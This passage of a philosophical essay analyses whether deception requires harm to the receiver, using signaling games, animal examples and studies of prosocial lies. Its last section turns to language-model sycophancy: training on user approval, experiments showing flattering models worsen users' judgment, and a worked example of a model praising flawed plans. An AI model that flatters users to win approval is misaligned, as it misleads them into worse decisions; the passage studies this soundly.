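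The average can also show a loss that the signal did not cause. When an amphibious female sends M2 in System 3.2, the male goes to the beach and gets 2. He would have gone there without a signal too, so M2 makes no difference to his payoff. But his no-signal average in that game is 4.7, so by that standard he has lost 2.7. That loss comes from meeting an amphibious female while he is on the beach, which would have happened anyway.

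The average suits Shea and colleagues' purpose of working out what signals mean, but it may not be a good measure of the harm a signal does on one occasion.

Shea and colleagues also argue, without using a baseline, that Skyrms's example is not deception because the receiver never responds to one state with an act that suits only another. The beach suits both terrestrial and amphibious females. In the display game, by contrast, a female who mates with a low-quality male has chosen an act that suits only high-quality males. This criterion describes the usual victim of deception well, but it concerns the kind of mistake the receiver makes, not how much he loses. A meerkat that runs from a false alarm makes this kind of mistake even if it was about to stop eating and so loses nothing.

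### A loss in one state and a gain on average

A receiver who loses in one state may still do better on average by listening. In System 1.2, the male gets 8 with a terrestrial female, 8 with an amphibious one and 10 with an aquatic one. Without signals, he would get 0, 10 and 10. Listening lowers his payoff by 2 when the female is amphibious but raises it by 8 when she is terrestrial, so his average rises from 6.7 to 8.7. He cannot get the gain without the loss, because he cannot tell which kind of female has sent M1.

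This is an instance of a general result. Let A\* be the receiver's best act without a signal. After any signal M, he could still choose A\*. If he makes his best response and chooses R(M) instead, then R(M) must have at least as high an expected payoff given M:

Σ Pr(S | M) × v(S, R(M)) ≥ Σ Pr(S | M) × v(S, A\*)

The sums are over all states. The difference between the two sides is the value of M's information to the receiver. This value is never negative for any signal, so it is never negative for the whole system. The receiver can lose from a signal only on particular occasions.

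The next table gives the value of information in System 1.2 and in the display game of Shea and colleagues, where some low-quality males send the same signal as high-quality males.

| What the value covers | System 1.2 | Display game |
|---|---|---|
| The misleading case alone | M1 from an amphibious female: 8 − 10 = −2 | A low-quality male displays and she accepts him: 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Every use of that signal | M1: 8 − 2.2 = 5.8 | Displays: 1 − 1 = 0 |
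| All signals together | 8.7 − 6.7 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

On average, the females in the display game neither gain nor lose from the males' displays, because low-quality males display just often enough to cancel the benefit of the information.

The result assumes that receiving signals doesn't reduce the receiver's fitness, which may not be true among relatives. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, honest signals can leave the donor worse off than no signals would. If the donor is related to the sender, the fitness the sender loses by signaling also reduces the donor's inclusive fitness. Once the sender has signaled, the information is worth having, but it may not be worth the loss that signaling causes them both.

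Lachmann and Bergstrom (2004), in *The disadvantage of combinatorial communication*, define deception by a negative value of information and distinguish several types of it. The result of their test depends on which row of the table one uses. Both games involve deception if the test covers only the misleading case, but neither does if it covers every use of a signal. In that second version, no game can involve deception when the receiver makes his best response to each signal.

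They identify an exception for combinatorial signals, which are built from parts according to rules, as sentences are. Cosma Shalizi's blog post *Every word she says is a lie, including 'and' and 'the'* (2005) summarizes the argument. People rarely hear most phrases often enough to learn what each one indicates as a whole, so they interpret phrases from their parts. A sender can then regularly use a particular phrase to the receiver's disadvantage, even at equilibrium.

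For example, some animals' calls might combine a word for a predator with a word for a direction. Listeners hear each word often and know how far to trust it, but they rarely hear "leopard" together with "north". If callers use this combination only when there is no leopard and there is food to the north, listeners who go by the usual meanings will run south and miss the food. They would do better to ignore this call, but they hear it too rarely to learn this, and they still benefit from listening to the system as a whole. Lachmann and Bergstrom suggest that this additional opportunity for deception may help explain why few if any species other than humans communicate combinatorially.

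### Receivers who trust a signal too much

A signal can also have negative value when the receiver misjudges how reliable it is. In *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, Braghieri (2023) studies such receivers, who choose what looks best given their beliefs, but he evaluates the results with the true probabilities. A driver who wrongly thinks he knows German may enter a parking garage through the gate marked "Ausfahrt" ("exit") and hit an oncoming car. He would have been better off if he had seen no sign and had stopped to look around.

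In the earlier example, eating, looking around and running give the meerkat payoffs of 10, 8 and 0 if there is no predator, and 0, 6 and 10 if there is one. Suppose the probability of "no predator" is normally 0.9 but falls to 0.6 after an alarm call. The last column gives the meerkat's true average payoff when it hears a call.

| Probability the meerkat gives to "no predator" after a call | What it does | Average payoff |
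|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (trusts the call too little) | Keeps eating | 6 |
| 0.6 (correct) | Looks around | 7.2 |
| 0.2 (trusts the call too much) | Runs | 4 |

A meerkat that ignored calls would keep eating and average 6. It would do no worse than that if it trusted the calls too little, but it would if it trusted them too much. Overreacting to a signal is therefore more dangerous than underreacting to it. Braghieri proves a general version of this for two states and two signals. Information never lowers a receiver's expected payoff, whatever the decision, if and only if his belief after each signal lies between the true prior probability and the probability that the signal justifies.

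Braghieri also divides the receiver's shortfall from full information into two parts. After a call, a meerkat that knew whether there was a predator would always get 10. The overtrusting meerkat gets 4, so it falls short by 6. Even a perfectly calibrated meerkat would get only 7.2 because the calls are unreliable, which accounts for 2.8 of the shortfall. The other 3.2 comes from the overtrusting meerkat's excessive trust. The full-information baseline combines these losses, so it does not show whether a receiver did badly because they had too little information or because they misread what they had.

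Braghieri defines deception as deliberately and successfully giving the receiver less accurate beliefs than he started with. This can happen only if the receiver misreads the signals, so there is always some decision in which communication leaves him worse off on average than no communication. With two states and two signals, it can never leave him better off. This definition links deception to average harm much more closely than Skyrms's does, but only by restricting deception to receivers who are wrong about how the sender behaves. Fallis and Lewis think deception should be possible at a poker table even if the receiver knows that the sender is engaged in it, since a player who knows exactly how often an opponent bluffs will still sometimes fold the better hand.

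A definition that requires harm on average would exclude successful bluffs against good players, and *Photuris* fireflies once the males they prey on have adjusted to them. A definition that requires harm on the particular occasion includes both cases, but this means that a victim of deception may be following a policy that serves him well.

### A fair arrangement that contains deception

Martínez accepts that Skyrms's definition captures an important part of what people mean by deception, but he objects to the further idea that the sender is manipulating the receiver. He thinks we should evaluate the whole channel, which is how likely each act is in each state given both players' strategies. Individual signals are only a means of constructing the channel.

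He illustrates this with Game 1. Some channels are efficient, in the sense that no other channel would make one player better off without making the other worse off. At one extreme is System 1.1, which gives the female an average of 10 and the male 8.7. At the other is a system in which terrestrial females send one signal and all others send a second, so that the male can always choose his best act. He then gets 10 and she gets 4.7. Both extremes are equilibria. Between them lies a range of compromises, and this is the one exactly in the middle:

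| State | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (terrestrial) | 3/10 | 0 | 7/10 |
| S2 (amphibious) | 0 | 7/10 | 3/10 |
| S3 (aquatic) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The female averages 7.3 and the male 9.3, so each is halfway between the two extremes. Both do considerably better than they would without signals. Martínez thinks a fully cooperative team designing a channel for two users with different needs could well choose this one.

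The simplest way to produce it is to have one signal for each act, with M1 leading to dry land, M2 to the water and M3 to the beach. An amphibious female then sends M3 three times in ten. When she does, the male's probabilities become 7/10 for terrestrial and 3/10 for amphibious, so the true state has become less probable. She gets 10 on the beach instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's test, she has deceived him, although the arrangement treats them equally. (Martínez says that M2 is deceptive too, but M2 always leads the male to his best act. Neither player gains or loses against full information, so it does not meet Skyrms's payoff conditions.)

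The male gets as much information at the female's preferred extreme as at his own. Martínez measures how much the acts depend on the state and finds 0.92 bits at both extremes. The extremes differ in which states the signals separate. The female prefers signals that show whether she is aquatic, while the male prefers signals that show whether she is terrestrial. Martínez concludes that if she manipulates him at one extreme, he manipulates her at the other by refusing to go to the beach.

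This is a strong objection to measuring harm against full information. In Game 1, the male's payoff with full information is his payoff at his own preferred extreme. Counting every shortfall from it as harm treats his ideal outcome as normal, so any compromise with the female looks like a loss she inflicted on him.

But the argument does not show that M3 is free of deception. A poker game between players with equal skill and equal stakes is fair, but each player still deceives the other by bluffing. M3 from an amphibious female also misleads the male. And the compromise is not an equilibrium, because a terrestrial or amphibious female could get 10 every time by always sending M3. Something other than the players' own interests would have to sustain it.

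The online essay *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* agrees that senders and receivers with different interests will be strategic about what their signals distinguish. But it argues that we can still separate signals that reflect what matters for the receiver's decision from signals designed to control it. Its example is a public health agency that advises people against getting masks during a shortage, so that doctors can have them. The advice may be best for the population as a whole even if a person who follows it would have been safer with a mask.

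A reader's comment on the essay suggests judging a signal against how most senders use the same code. Listeners normally do well by taking such signals to represent reality, and a deceiver exploits this habit so that it fails to bring its usual benefit. This gives another baseline, the payoff the receiver usually gets by responding to the signal as he does. A meerkat that runs from a drongo's false alarm does worse than meerkats usually do by running from alarms. But in System 1.2, a male who takes an amphibious female to the beach gets 8, which is what he always gets by responding to M1, so this baseline shows no harm.

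### Uses that would undermine the receiver's response

Godfrey-Smith's definition of deception contains a kind of harm test, although it does not mention harm. It covers uses of a signal that would undermine the current arrangement if they became more common, which he calls "non-maintaining". Fallis and Lewis make this precise. Suppose a sender sometimes sends signal M in state S. If she sent it there more often and the receiver would at some point do better to respond to M differently, then sending M in S is a non-maintaining use.

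This can happen only if his current response is not the best act in S. If it were, making S more probable would only strengthen his reasons for choosing it. Every non-maintaining use therefore harms the receiver on the full-information baseline. But a use can harm him in this sense without being non-maintaining, because his response may do so well in other states that he should keep it. The test compares how much he loses by this response in S with how much he gains from it in other states, supposing that the sender sends M in S more and more often.

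The test works well for simple cases. If drongos gave many more false alarms, a meerkat would do better to look around or keep eating when it heard one. But Fallis and Lewis show that the test gives the wrong results in System 1.2. It misses the misleading M1, because the male should still go to the beach even if every amphibious female sent it. It also picks out M2, although M2 informs him when an amphibious female sends it, raising the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 7/9 and lowering the probabilities of both false ones. The test picks out M2 because he would be confident enough that the sender was amphibious to take her to the water if amphibious females sent it with a probability above 8/9, instead of 7/9.

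One could try to repair the test by requiring that the receiver go back to what he would do without a signal. Fallis and Lewis reply that M2 meets this requirement too, because the receiver would also go to the water without a signal.

M2 is a poor candidate for deception because sending it more often would give the male more information about the female's type. If amphibious females always sent M2, M1 would come only from terrestrial females, so the male could safely take any female who sent M1 to dry land. His average payoff would rise from 8.7 to 9.3, while the female's would fall from 10 to 4.5.

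## Misinformed receivers who end up better off

If deception must harm the receiver, a signal that misinforms him but leaves him better off is not deceptive. Critics of the harm condition offer white lies, doctors' false reassurances and at least one bird call as counterexamples. Whether these cases refute the condition depends on why the false information helps the receiver.

### Why false information can help

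A false signal may help the receiver only in comparison with no signal. Suppose a thirsty walker comes to a well whose water contains bacteria but would be safe if he boiled it. The owner wants to keep strangers away, so she tells him the water contains arsenic, and he walks on to the next village, thirsty but healthy. If she had said nothing, he would have assumed the water was clean, drunk it and fallen ill. If he had known the truth, he would have boiled it. The lie is better for him than silence but worse than the truth, like the misleading laboratory report that still led the doctor to a fairly good drug. This case is a counterexample only to a harm condition that uses the no-signal baseline.

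Other receivers would respond badly to the truth. Suppose a fire breaks out backstage in a crowded theater. If the manager announces it, people will rush for the doors and some will get hurt. Instead she says that the lead actor is ill and the show is over, and everyone walks out safely. Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, gives a similar example of officials who conceal a security threat to avoid a national panic. The theater audience does better than it would have with silence or an honest announcement. It also does no worse than the full-information baseline, because walking out calmly is the best response to a fire.

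In a third kind of case, the belief itself affects how well off the receiver is. Birch imagines a student who asks whether his essay is the worst in the class. It is, but the teacher says it isn't. If he would do the same things whatever she said, the lie just spares him embarrassment. The proof that no signal can give a receiver more than his full-information payoff assumes that his payoff depends only on the state and his act. If hope or embarrassment also affects his payoff, a receiver who makes perfect decisions may still be better off not knowing the truth.

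| Receiver | With silence | With the false signal | With the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Drinks and falls ill | Stays healthy but thirsty | Boils the water and drinks |
| Audience | Stays in a burning building | Walks out safely | Rushes out, with injuries |
| Student | Keeps wondering | Feels relieved | Feels embarrassed |

The lies to the audience and the student are counterexamples on all three baselines.

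### The purr call of the pied babbler

Birch's animal example is the southern pied babbler, a Kalahari bird that lives in family groups of three to ten adults and their young. Adults give a "purr" call when they bring food to the nest. By 14 days old, the nestlings have learned to associate this call with food, and they beg when they hear it.

In a 2008 experiment, Nichola Raihani and Amanda Ridley showed that the nestlings learn this association from the feeding visits. They played recorded purr calls during feeding visits to some nests when the nestlings were 9 to 11 days old. These nestlings responded to the call by day 11, about two days earlier than usual. Playing the calls between visits had no effect.

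After the young leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food to give. Raihani and Ridley (2007), in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, report that adults seem to use these calls to get fledglings to move, for example away from predators. Fledglings responded the same way to recordings of calls made with and without food, which suggests that they expected food in both cases. Those that approached got no food but still benefited. According to Birch, some of these calls come in the minutes after an alarm call. They draw the fledglings toward the adult and away from where the predator appeared.

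The same call can be honest even when the caller doesn't hand over any food. Radford and Ridley (2006), in *Recruitment Calling*, watched 48 adults in 12 groups. Foraging adults sometimes purred, but only when alone at a patch with plenty of food that was easy to share. Another bird approached within 20 seconds after 82 of 108 calls. Fledglings that could already feed themselves responded more often than adults, and they found more food at the new patch than at their previous ones. These calls correctly indicated food, but the calls that follow an alarm may be deceptive.

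Birch argues that these calls meet all four of his conditions:

- The call must elicit some behavior, and it does, because the fledgling approaches the adult.
- The fledgling must respond because the behavior is useful in some other situation, which the call makes more probable. Here the other situation is the arrival of food. Nestlings are also more likely to beg after a purr call if they are hungry, which makes sense for a food signal but not for a warning.
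- The call must be part of a strategy. Adults regularly teach the young what the call means and later use it without food.
- Selection must have maintained the strategy partly because of how receivers respond. Fledglings that follow the call can escape predators, and they are usually relatives of the caller. Birch considers this a reasonable hypothesis rather than an established fact.

The second condition is the most doubtful. Birch requires that the effects of responding when a predator is near have not shaped the fledgling's response, through either learning or natural selection. Fledglings learn to associate the call with food. But selection may have favored nestlings that learn this easily, partly because they later followed adults away from predators. If so, fledglings approach partly because doing so helped earlier birds escape predators, and the call is not deceptive by Birch's definition.

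If the call is deceptive, it is a clear counterexample to the harm condition. The fledgling has not yet learned to respond to alarm calls as adults do, so the honest signal alone may not get it to safety. The same is true of the theater audience, though because of panic rather than inexperience.

The call is less clearly a counterexample to the sender-benefit condition, because nobody knows how much it harms the caller. Parents that save their own young increase their own reproductive success, so biologists would not normally call this altruism. Birch thinks other members of the group may well reduce their own reproductive success by calling, because the call might occasionally attract the predator and has no obvious benefit for the caller that would make up for this.

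The measured costs come from other uses of the call. In the 2008 study, adults that purred at high rates gained less weight. Radford and Ridley found that adults that purred at a food patch stayed for an average of 99 seconds if another bird joined them and 140 seconds if none did, probably because two birds use up the food faster. They also suggest that helping young birds survive may benefit the whole group, because larger groups may be safer from predators and stronger in contests with neighbors. If this applies to fledglings saved from predators, a helper may gain on balance, and the deception would be mutualistic rather than altruistic.

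### White lies and false hope

Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, cite research in which adults lied in about a fifth of their everyday social interactions, mostly to benefit someone else. They distinguish these prosocial lies from white lies, which have small stakes and may benefit only the liar. Some prosocial lies have large stakes, as when a doctor gives a dying patient an overly hopeful prognosis.

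Lupoli defines prosocial lies by what the liar intends, partly because liars often cannot predict the consequences. The harm condition concerns what actually happens to the receiver, so a kind lie is a counterexample only if it helps the receiver.

Even a simple white lie may not comfort anyone who knows the liar's habits. Suppose each of 20 students asks the teacher whether his essay is the worst, and each starts with a probability of 5 percent that it is. If they know that she always says no, her answer tells them nothing, and the probability stays at 5 percent. She has spared the worst student the truth without misleading him. But if she tells the worst student the truth half the time and lies the other half, a student who hears "no" will lower the probability to

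(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6 percent

A "no" now misleads the worst student and makes him feel better. The other students are slightly worse off, because a teacher who never lied could have reassured them completely. If each student's worry is proportional to the probability that he is the worst, the average worry in the class is the same whatever the teacher's policy, because by Bayes's rule the probabilities average out to 5 percent. The lies reduce total worry only if being certain of being the worst is disproportionately more painful than suspecting it.

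A doctor's false reassurance is harder to evaluate because it can change what the patient does. Suppose a patient has a few months to live. If he knows this, he will stop working and spend the time with his family, which is worth 6 to him. If he expects to recover, he will keep working, which is worth 3. He also gets h × p from hope, where p is the probability he gives to recovery and h is how much hope matters to him. The truth reduces p to 0, and false reassurance raises it to 0.8. His total payoff is 6 with the truth and 3 + 0.8h with the lie, so the lie is better for him only if h is greater than 3.75, assuming he never finds out.

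If the patient would have kept working even after hearing the truth, a little comfort is enough to make the lie better for him. The doctor therefore has to judge what he would do with the truth and how much he values hope. If she lies without asking him, the deception is paternalistic, even if she judges correctly.

### Do people agree that a lie helped them?

Levine and Schweitzer tested how people react to a lie that clearly benefits them. In their first study, 125 people recruited online played a game with a partner who knew the result of a coin flip and reported it to them. The participants then chose heads or tails without knowing the payoffs. A correct choice paid the partner $2 and the participant nothing, while a wrong choice paid the partner $1.75 and the participant $1. The partner, who worked with the experimenters, either told the selfish truth or gave up 25 cents to tell a helpful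 lie.

This lie helps the receiver because the truth about the coin would lead him to make a worse choice. If he knew how the coin landed but not what each choice pays, he would pick the right answer and get nothing. If he knew both, he would deliberately pick the wrong answer and get the same dollar that the lie gives him.

Participants then played a trust game with the same partner. In a standard trust game, one player can keep some money or pass it to a partner. Any money passed grows, and the partner decides how much to return. Participants trusted partners who had lied to help them more than partners who had told the selfish truth. People who only observed such a lie also trusted the liar more, so participants were not just returning a favor. When Levine and Schweitzer varied honesty and intentions separately, only intentions affected this kind of trust.

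In a different game, which measured whether people would rely on what their partner said, helpful lies reduced trust. People may therefore think a liar means well and still be less inclined to believe what the liar says.

People react much less favorably when the benefit is debatable. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018), in *Paternalistic lies*, report seven studies with 2,260 participants. They call a lie paternalistic if the liar means to help but has to guess what is in the other person's interest. In a pilot study, they asked 90 people for an example of a lie meant to help or protect someone else, and 36 percent said the liar had only assumed that lying was best.

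Five of the seven studies used another coin game, in which a computer secretly played the sender and chose its message at random. After choosing, participants learned how the coin had really landed and what each choice paid. The supposed sender had nothing to gain either way. In one study, the truth and the lie led to different gambles, one safer and the other with a larger prize, which people in a pretest had found about equally attractive overall. When 148 other people actually played the sender, those who lied generally said they had chosen the message that was best for the receiver.

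Participants judged the paternalistic liars harshly. They doubted the liars' good intentions, felt that the lies violated their autonomy and thought the liars had misjudged their preferences. The gambles were about equally attractive, so a worse outcome on average cannot explain these reactions. Participants disliked the liars even when the lie got them the outcome they preferred.

Asking people afterwards whether a lie helped them is an unreliable way to measure its benefit. Lupoli and colleagues expected people to like an outcome less once they knew that a lie had produced it, much as consumers resist an expert's recommendation when it contradicts their first impression. Participants in the coin games always learned the truth, but many white lies go undiscovered, and people who never discover the lie don't have this reaction.

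People are more forgiving when the liar knows what they want. In one study described in Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, participants judged false praise for a colleague's presentation more moral if she had said that she preferred comfort to candor. Explaining later that the lie was well meant did not improve the liar's moral standing. In the Chicago Booth press release *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine says that people welcome deception when they agree that it makes them better off, but prefer honesty if there is any doubt.

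### Are the exceptions too rare to matter?

A defender of the harm condition could set human lies aside and point out that Birch found only one persuasive example among animals. Birch suspects that helpful deception is rare in nature because it requires the sender to know more than the receiver about both the situation and the best response to it. Past encounters with that situation must have shaped the sender's behavior but not the receiver's. This can easily happen between adults and their young, but it is hard to imagine elsewhere. Levine and Schweitzer created a similar difference in knowledge artificially by telling only the sender what each choice paid.

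Helpful deception may also tend to disappear by becoming honest. If receivers keep benefiting from a false signal, the benefit becomes part of why they respond, and the signal is no longer deceptive by Birch's definition. Helpful deception can last longer if the receivers are always new to the situation, as each brood of babblers is.

The rarity of misinformed receivers who end up better off is, alone, a weak reason to keep the harm condition, because dropping it would reclassify very few real cases. A better reason is that the condition is a simple way to avoid counting a well-meaning sender as deceptive when she has too few signals.

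### Technical terms and what researchers look for

Defenders can also reply that "deception" is a technical term in biology and doesn't have to cover everything people ordinarily call deception. Biologists already use "altruism" for behavior that lowers an animal's own fitness and raises another's, whatever its motives. They could likewise reserve "deception" for signals that harm the receiver, even if this excludes white lies.

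Artiga and Paternotte hold that a definition of deception should, other things being equal, include the cases that count as deception in science and common sense. They also want one account to cover both humans and animals, partly because biologists already rely on intuitions about human deception when they define animal deception. This argument has some force against theorists such as Skyrms, who see human and animal deception as similar, but less against a biologist who wants a term only for fieldwork.

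Birch accepts that a technical term may depart from ordinary usage, but he objects that the harm condition leads researchers to overlook helpful deception or describe it as something else. They then don't compare the purr call with the drongo's false alarms, although both senders exploit a response the receiver acquired for another situation.

The babbler research supports part of this argument. Raihani and Ridley describe the purr call in terms of parental care and teaching, and Birch notes that they do not use the word "deception" in print. But Raihani and Ridley still discovered the behavior and tested how the young respond to it, so the case is better evidence that a narrow definition can hide a resemblance than that it prevents discoveries. It is only one case, and they may have had other reasons for their wording.

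Calling the purr call deceptive would suggest further research. Biologists could test whether fledglings stop approaching after an alarm as they learn that no food follows, or keep approaching because they have learned that it is safer near an adult. The first result would suggest that the call had worked by misleading them, and the second that it was becoming an honest signal of safety.

The harm condition can also guide research by directing attention to the losses that make receivers resist. But biologists can study these losses while defining deception broadly, by distinguishing harmful from helpful deception. Birch says that his argument is not decisive, and it would be weak if the broader definition included many ordinary signals. If it doesn't, the broader definition is more useful because it groups similar cases together without obscuring who benefits.

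### Lost choices and lost trust

Another reply is that a kind lie does harm the receiver, because he loses a choice or can no longer trust the liar. As Levine puts it, "There's always some cost." The experiments partly support this reply, since people felt that paternalistic lies violated their autonomy, and they relied less on the word of someone who had told a helpful lie.

Losing a choice can be a serious harm, as when the dying patient keeps working and loses the chance to spend his last months with his family. But his payoff of 3 instead of 6 already reflects this loss, and the lie may still leave him better off if hope matters enough to him. The student with the worst essay loses no choice if he would have done the same things anyway.

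A defender of the harm condition could answer that misinforming someone always harms him, because it takes away some of his control over what he believes. Every deception would then harm its victim by definition, and the condition would no longer exclude anything. Even a well-meaning sender with too few signals would meet it, since he also misinforms the receiver in Skyrms's sense.

Lost trust is a more definite harm, but it usually occurs only if the victim discovers the lie. If lost trust were what made a kind lie deceptive, the lie would not be deceptive until then. Trusting a liar less can also make the victim's beliefs more accurate. It harms him if he later ignores something true and useful that the liar tells him, but this harm may be smaller than the benefit of the lie.

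Fledglings presumably don't care about autonomy, but they could lose trust in the simple sense that, if too many purr calls came without food, they might stop responding and miss some meals. This would be a small loss for a fledgling that has just escaped a predator.

### Deceptive or wrong?

Whether an act is deceptive is a separate question from whether it is wrong. The firefly deceives her prey but does nothing wrong, because she is incapable of wrongdoing. The harm condition may seem natural because calling a person deceptive is usually a criticism.

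People also separate the two questions when they judge human lies. *Are Liars Ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) reports three studies in which people judged prosocial liars to be more moral than those who told the truth. In the study of false praise, the colleague hears the same untrue compliment whether or not she has said that she prefers comfort. Her stated preference changes how moral the compliment seems, but it is still false and the speaker still means her to believe it.

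These results concern what people find acceptable, which may differ from what is right. Lupoli takes no position on whether lying is wrong in itself. Kant and the philosopher Sissela Bok object to deception partly because it interferes with a person's right to the truth, and this objection can apply even when the lie helps that person. Someone who cares only about consequences may reply that a doctor's false reassurance is right if it leaves the patient better off.

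A harm condition would make this disagreement harder to state, because it implies that the doctor has not deceived the patient if her reassurance helps him. Without the condition, both sides can agree that she deceived him and argue about whether she should have.

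## Flattering language models: the user's approval and the user's interests

In a signaling game, whoever sets up the game specifies the receiver's payoffs. Companies that train language models have no such specification for their users, so they rely partly on whether users like a model's answers. But people can like an answer that misleads them into a bad decision. Whether such an answer meets a receiver-harm condition depends on what counts as the user's payoff.

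### How training rewards approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a base model on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The process resembles Skyrms's urns of colored balls, where a sender uses a signal more often after it has been rewarded.

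If people give higher scores to answers that agree with them, this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers first measured it as agreement with explicit claims, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader kind that they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. A model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while contradicting them.

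Human ratings may favor flattery less than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets in which people chose between responses. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure toward flattery therefore seems real but limited to some cases.

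At least four quantities could count as the user's payoff:

- the rating the user gives the answer;
- the preference the user states, for example by asking for encouragement;
- what the user would want if they knew the relevant facts;
- how well things go for the user afterwards.

### A constructed example: the plan review

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks a model to review a plan that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. The model can tell which it is, and either praises or criticizes the plan. The user then carries out the plan or revises it, with these payoffs.

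| | Sound plan | Flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | 0 |
| Revise | 5 | 8 |

The model praises every sound plan and half of the flawed ones. The user rates praise 9 and criticism 4. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a praised plan is sound is

(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The next table gives the user's expected payoffs.

| What the user hears | Probability that the plan is flawed | Go ahead | Revise | Best response |
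|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 5 | 6.5 | Revise |
| Praise | 1/3 | 6.7 | 6 | Go ahead |
| Criticism | 1 | 0 | 8 | Revise |

When the model praises a flawed plan, the user's probability that the plan is flawed falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the praise misleads him on any measure of accuracy. He goes ahead and gets 0. He would have revised the plan and got 8 if he had known about the flaw, if the model had criticized the plan, or if he had received no review. He therefore loses 8 against any of the usual baselines.

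His ratings give the opposite result. He rates the praise 9 and would have rated criticism 4, so if the rating is his payoff, the praise left him 5 points better off. A definition with a receiver-harm condition would then not count the praise as deceptive.

The user still gains slightly from listening to this model. On average he gets

1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 8 = 7

and without a review he would get 6.5. His losses from misleading praise are smaller than his gains from going ahead with sound plans.

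But training that rewards only ratings would not stop at this half-honest policy, as the next table shows.

| Share of flawed plans the model praises | Average rating | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 9 |
| Half | 7.75 | 7 |
| All | 9 | 6.5 |

The last column assumes that the user knows what share of flawed plans the model praises. Once that share exceeds 5/8, he does better to revise every plan, as he would without a review. If the model praises everything, its praise gives him no information and does not mislead him. But if he trusts it as he would an honest reviewer, he goes ahead with every plan and averages 5, which is worse than having no review.

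If users rate praise even slightly higher than criticism, the average rating rises with every additional flawed plan that the model praises, so the gap need not be as wide as the one between 9 and 4. A small gap does make it easier for another reward signal, such as one for accuracy, to outweigh the pressure to praise.

### When the praise itself has value

Ratings do not fit easily into a standard signaling game, because payoffs in such a game depend on the state and the receiver's act, while a rating is given to the message. Two users with equally flawed plans could both revise them but give different ratings because one heard praise and the other criticism. Two of the three baselines also include no rating, because a user who already knows the truth, or who receives no review, has no message to rate.

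One could instead add the pleasure of praise to the payoff from the plan, as with the patient who values hope. Cheng, Lee and colleagues point out in their 2025 preprint, which has the same title as the published article, that people get utility from thinking well of themselves. Suppose each rating point is worth w to the user. His payoff from a flawed plan is then 0 + 9w if the model praises it and 8 + 4w if the model criticizes it, so praise is better for him only if w exceeds 1.6.

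That could easily be true of a poem for a friend's birthday, where little depends on whether he revises it. It is less likely to be true of a plan to put his savings into a restaurant. If we use the rating as his whole payoff, we assume that he doesn't care what happens to the restaurant.

### What flattering answers do to people's judgment

The most detailed evidence on whether people approve of answers that worsen their judgment comes from Cheng and colleagues. They first tested how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, counting only responses that clearly took a side. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these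 posters were, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a signature. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or sided with the community against them. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported or opposed them.

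The table shows how much the flattering replies changed participants' answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
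| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who read flattering replies were also less likely to apologize or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute (50 percent versus 75 percent). They preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends, like the user in the plan review who prefers praise for a flawed plan.

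Telling participants that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less and rate it lower, but the flattery influenced their judgment just as much. The flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often described the flattering models as fair or honest, which suggests that many were closer to the user who trusts all praise than to the one who discounts it.

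The imagined disputes provide the best evidence that flattery makes people's beliefs less accurate, because the community's verdict is an independent, though imperfect, standard for judging them. The live chats have no such standard. According to the preprint, the researchers told one model to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. The second model was therefore not an honest adviser, and some participants who talked to it may have become too critical of themselves.

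Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who want an outside view but get flattery could do worse than if they had never asked. The experiments do not test this comparison with the no-signal baseline, because every participant received a reply. As in the plan review, a flattering model can be worse than silence on one occasion and still be better than no model on average.

It is also unclear how much flattery harms users by making them unwilling to apologize. Some of the harm falls on the person who doesn't get an apology. A definition of deception based only on the payoff to the receiver, here the user, would leave out this harm, although it may be the most important effect of the flattery.

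Other effects may appear only after repeated use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study with up to 12 sessions per person over three weeks. If talking to a flattering model gradually makes conversations with friends feel less rewarding, as the title indicates, the rating for any single answer will not reflect that harm.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

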